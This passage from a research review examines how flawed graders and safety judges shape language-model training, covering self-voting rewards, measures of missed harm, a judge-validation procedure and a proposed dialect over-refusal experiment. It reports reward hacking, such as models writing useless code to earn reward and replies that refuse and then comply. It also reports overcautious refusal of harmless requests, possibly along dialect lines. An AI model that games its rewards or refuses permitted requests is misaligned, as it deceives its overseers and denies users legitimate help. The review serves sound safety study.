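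Correct verdicts about single answers didn't carry over much to new questions either. Training with graders that had the right answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a grader that had none. But the form of an answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Whether a pattern carries over depends on whether the model can detect it in the question or in its own reply.

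In arithmetic training, wrongful rejections have seemed much less harmful than wrongful acceptances. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered a grader that checked decimal sums. When it rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar final accuracy. When it accepted any reply containing the word "python", they learned to write useless code, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

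The difference probably comes from the choices each model had. Egashira and colleagues' models could earn the full reward by giving the same answer in another format. Yue and Vance's judges tended to reject an answer because of its question, so rewording it would rarely have helped. Answering "I don't know", however, always earned half the reward. Safety training resembles the second case if refusing reliably earns a chatbot reward.

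Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. If a grader systematically accepts a kind of output it should reject, a model can learn to produce that output, sometimes even when such acceptances are rare at first.

### The student's own vote

If training passes on so little of a grader's knowledge, the grader may not need any. Yue and Vance tried grading a model by its agreement with itself. Before training, they had the model answer each practice question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

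This needed no judge or labels and did about as well as the real answer key. Averaged over two models and three question sets, the reward on new questions was 0.2 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. The trained models declined only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known.

The method failed for Qwen on the quiz dataset TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Qwen was overconfident there, and answers it gave 20 to 25 times out of 32 were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 matching answers solved the problem, but an operator would need some labeled questions to find the right number.

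Longer training may also be riskier. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with majority-vote rewards in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance took the vote once, before training, so the model couldn't change the answers it was graded against, but their runs lasted only 120 steps.

Self-voting has a more basic weakness in safety training, because a model's agreement with itself is a poor sign of whether a reply is harmful, though it is a fair sign of whether the model knows a country's capital. If the model already refused most harmless requests in African American English (AAE), a vote would reward it for continuing to refuse them.

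### Share and amount of missed harm

Lee and colleagues studied harm that a grader fails to notice. Their main grader, Jev, gives the probability p that a reply is harmful. A reply to a harmful request received a reward of 1 − p, while a reply to any other request received one minus the probability that it was a refusal. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for 300 steps.

A verdict counted as confident if Jev gave either answer a probability of at least 0.93. In a two-judge system, Jev's less confident verdicts would go to a stronger judge, but a harmful reply that Jev confidently passed would never reach it. The danger was that the models would learn to write more replies like the 30 harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed before training.

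This would be a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias. Lee and colleagues looked for it with two measures of missed harm:

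share = harmful replies confidently passed / all harmful replies

amount = harmful replies confidently passed / all replies to harmful requests

The amount is therefore the share multiplied by the rate of harmful replies. These are the results from one Llama run:

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to harmful requests that were harmful | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Share of those that Jev confidently passed | 14.3% | 18.1% |
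| Amount of missed harm | 1.48% | 0.54% |

The amount of harm that Jev missed fell by almost two thirds. Its share of the remaining harm rose because training removed detectable harm faster. The rise in share looks like reward hacking only when considered without the fall in the amount.

The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. These figures rely on another model, Qwen3Guard, to classify replies as harmful, and it could make some of the same mistakes as Jev. With gpt-oss-120b as the reference model instead, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

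Human labels suggest that the amounts themselves are too high. Annotators examined 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, and only 13.3% of them were harmful according to the final labels. The two annotators often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.21 over the whole audit. Much of the apparent blind spot therefore consisted of harmless or debatable replies.

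A yes-or-no reward from the same judge, which gave 1 when p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, did worse on Llama. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. With this reward, a reply with a 45% chance of being harmful gets as much as one with a 1% chance, so training doesn't push the model further below the threshold. In 92% of the groups of eight replies to a harmful request, every reply got the same reward and the model learned nothing from the comparison, compared with 70% to 75% of groups under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues didn't test the yes-or-no reward on Qwen.

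The problem would not have shown up on a benchmark such as HarmBench, where the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama fell from 0.287 to about 0.165 with the yes-or-no reward. With the probability reward, it fell to 0.040 and 0.153 in the two runs. When the researchers also rewarded helpfulness on other requests, it fell to 0.017 and 0.033, and the model gave more helpful answers than it had before training.

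Qwen refused more harmless requests after training, even though the judge had no confident false alarms. Before training, it refused 18% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused 48% and 77% after training with the probability reward, and 70% and 27% after training with the helpfulness reward. Llama's refusal rate rose in some cases and fell in others. Lee and colleagues didn't report which kinds of harmless request the models refused.

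### Four stages of validation

Lee and colleagues turned their checks into a procedure for validating a safety judge:

1. Before training, fix the judge's question and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of confident verdicts are correct on 100 labeled replies.
2. Still before training, run the judge on a larger set of human-labeled replies. Count confident misses and confident false alarms, compare the judge with other classifiers, and check whether claims of safety added to a reply change the verdict.
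3. During training, have two other models score the replies. A significant fall in the amount of missed harm passes the test, and a significant rise calls for a different judge or reward. If the change is unclear, or the two models disagree about a rise, people must decide.
4. Have people label a sample of replies from late in training, including some that the judge confidently passed.

When a new version of the judge comes out, the developer repeats the second stage, checks the threshold, and applies the third stage to any new training. If the developer switches to a completely different judge, they have to repeat all four stages.

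The third stage needs two reference models because one can miss the problem. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard as the grader, Qwen3Guard's labels showed no significant change, but gpt-oss-120b's showed missed harm rising from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run. Most of the replies behind this increase began with a refusal but then complied. This pattern resembles the bias of the safety judges that favored harmful replies that began with an apology.

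Stronger models couldn't replace the human audit. Annotators found ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. The procedure needs testing on other judges, because the researchers fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on the results.

The procedure focuses on harm that the judge misses. A judge that wrongly rejected good answers to one group of users could pass all four stages, because the second stage counts false alarms only in total. Yue and Vance suggest a check that could find this problem, in which the developer scores answers that the untrained model gives consistently, or that people have confirmed, and counts the judge's rejections by kind of question.

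Even this check works only if the developer chooses the right categories. The strict judges rejected 18% of Llama's confident, correct answers to practice questions about capitals, the lowest rate among the ten kinds of question. Most of those questions were about familiar countries, which hid the problem with former states. A developer who sorted requests by topic could overlook a problem with a dialect in the same way.

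Checks before training also can't show which errors a model will learn to exploit. In a control run for *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the judge accepted a certain type of wrong answer, but the model gave only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the error. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on the model's own replies at the start and end of training.

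### An experiment on dialect

Neither experiment tested dialect or identity terms. Yue and Vance studied facts, and Lee and colleagues studied missed harm. But the model can recognize dialect in a new request, just as it can recognize a former state. Llama learned from a dozen examples to treat former states differently, and the grammar of AAE is probably at least as easy to detect.

Two findings also give reason for doubt. Yue and Vance began a similar study of refusals, using 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, but trained no models because the judges' wrongful rejections didn't concentrate in any category. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested lost only about 4 points of accuracy on AAE, a much smaller effect than rejecting eleven answers out of twelve. But a strict threshold could magnify the effect of a small difference in scores, as it did for "Rome".

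Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests even when every label is correct. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested it on versions with the harm edited out. Its refusal rate on these harmless versions rose from 4% to 100%. When the training data also contained ordinary harmless requests paired with answers, the rate was still 71%, though it fell to 45% for looser paraphrases. The model had learned to associate refusal with harmless wording that appeared in the harmful requests. If most of the AAE in a training set came from harmful requests, a model could learn to associate refusal with the dialect too.

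The closest precedent is *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which used labeled news comments to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. It then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method doubled GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with the strongest setting of another method.

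Xu and colleagues blame biased labels, but they had no version with unbiased labels for comparison. They didn't use reinforcement learning or measure refusals. No published study seems to have set a grader's errors on African American English (AAE) requests by hand, trained a chatbot with that grader, and then measured over-refusal by dialect.

For such an experiment, AAE speakers would write and check matched requests in AAE and SAE. Half of the requests in each variety would be harmful, so that dialect alone would not predict harm. People would label each request as harmful or harmless in advance, so that the researchers would know when the grader was wrong.

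They would then train the same model with three graders:

| Grader | Good answers to harmless requests that it rejects |
|---|---|
| Accurate | None |
| Biased | A set number, all to requests in AAE |
| Random | The same number, spread over both varieties |

The biased and random graders make equally many errors, so any difference between their models must come from where the errors fall. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0 and a refusal earns s. If the grader rejects a share e of good answers to AAE requests, refusing earns more on average when:

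e > 1 − s

For refusing to earn more than answering, the grader must reject more than half of the good answers if a refusal earns 0.5, and more than 90% if it earns 0.1. Penalizing refusals of harmless requests should therefore protect against this bias. But the experiment should also include lower error rates, because Llama gave up most former capitals after a strict grader rejected only four of twelve answers.

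After training, the researchers would compare refusals of new harmless requests:

effect = (AAE refusal rate − SAE refusal rate) with the biased grader − the same difference with the accurate grader

The subtraction matters because a model may treat the two varieties differently for other reasons. The new requests should include topics absent from training, to check that the model is responding to dialect and not to subject matter. The test should also use many different requests, because repeating a few adds little. Kondapally and colleagues found that once Llama 3.1 8B had refused to rate a tweet, it was more likely to refuse the same tweet again. Each grader would also need several training runs, because Yue and Vance's results varied so much.

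The same design would work for identity terms, using pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user mentions, say, being gay. The results could differ from those for dialect, since an identity term may be a single word in a long request, while AAE grammar can appear in every sentence.
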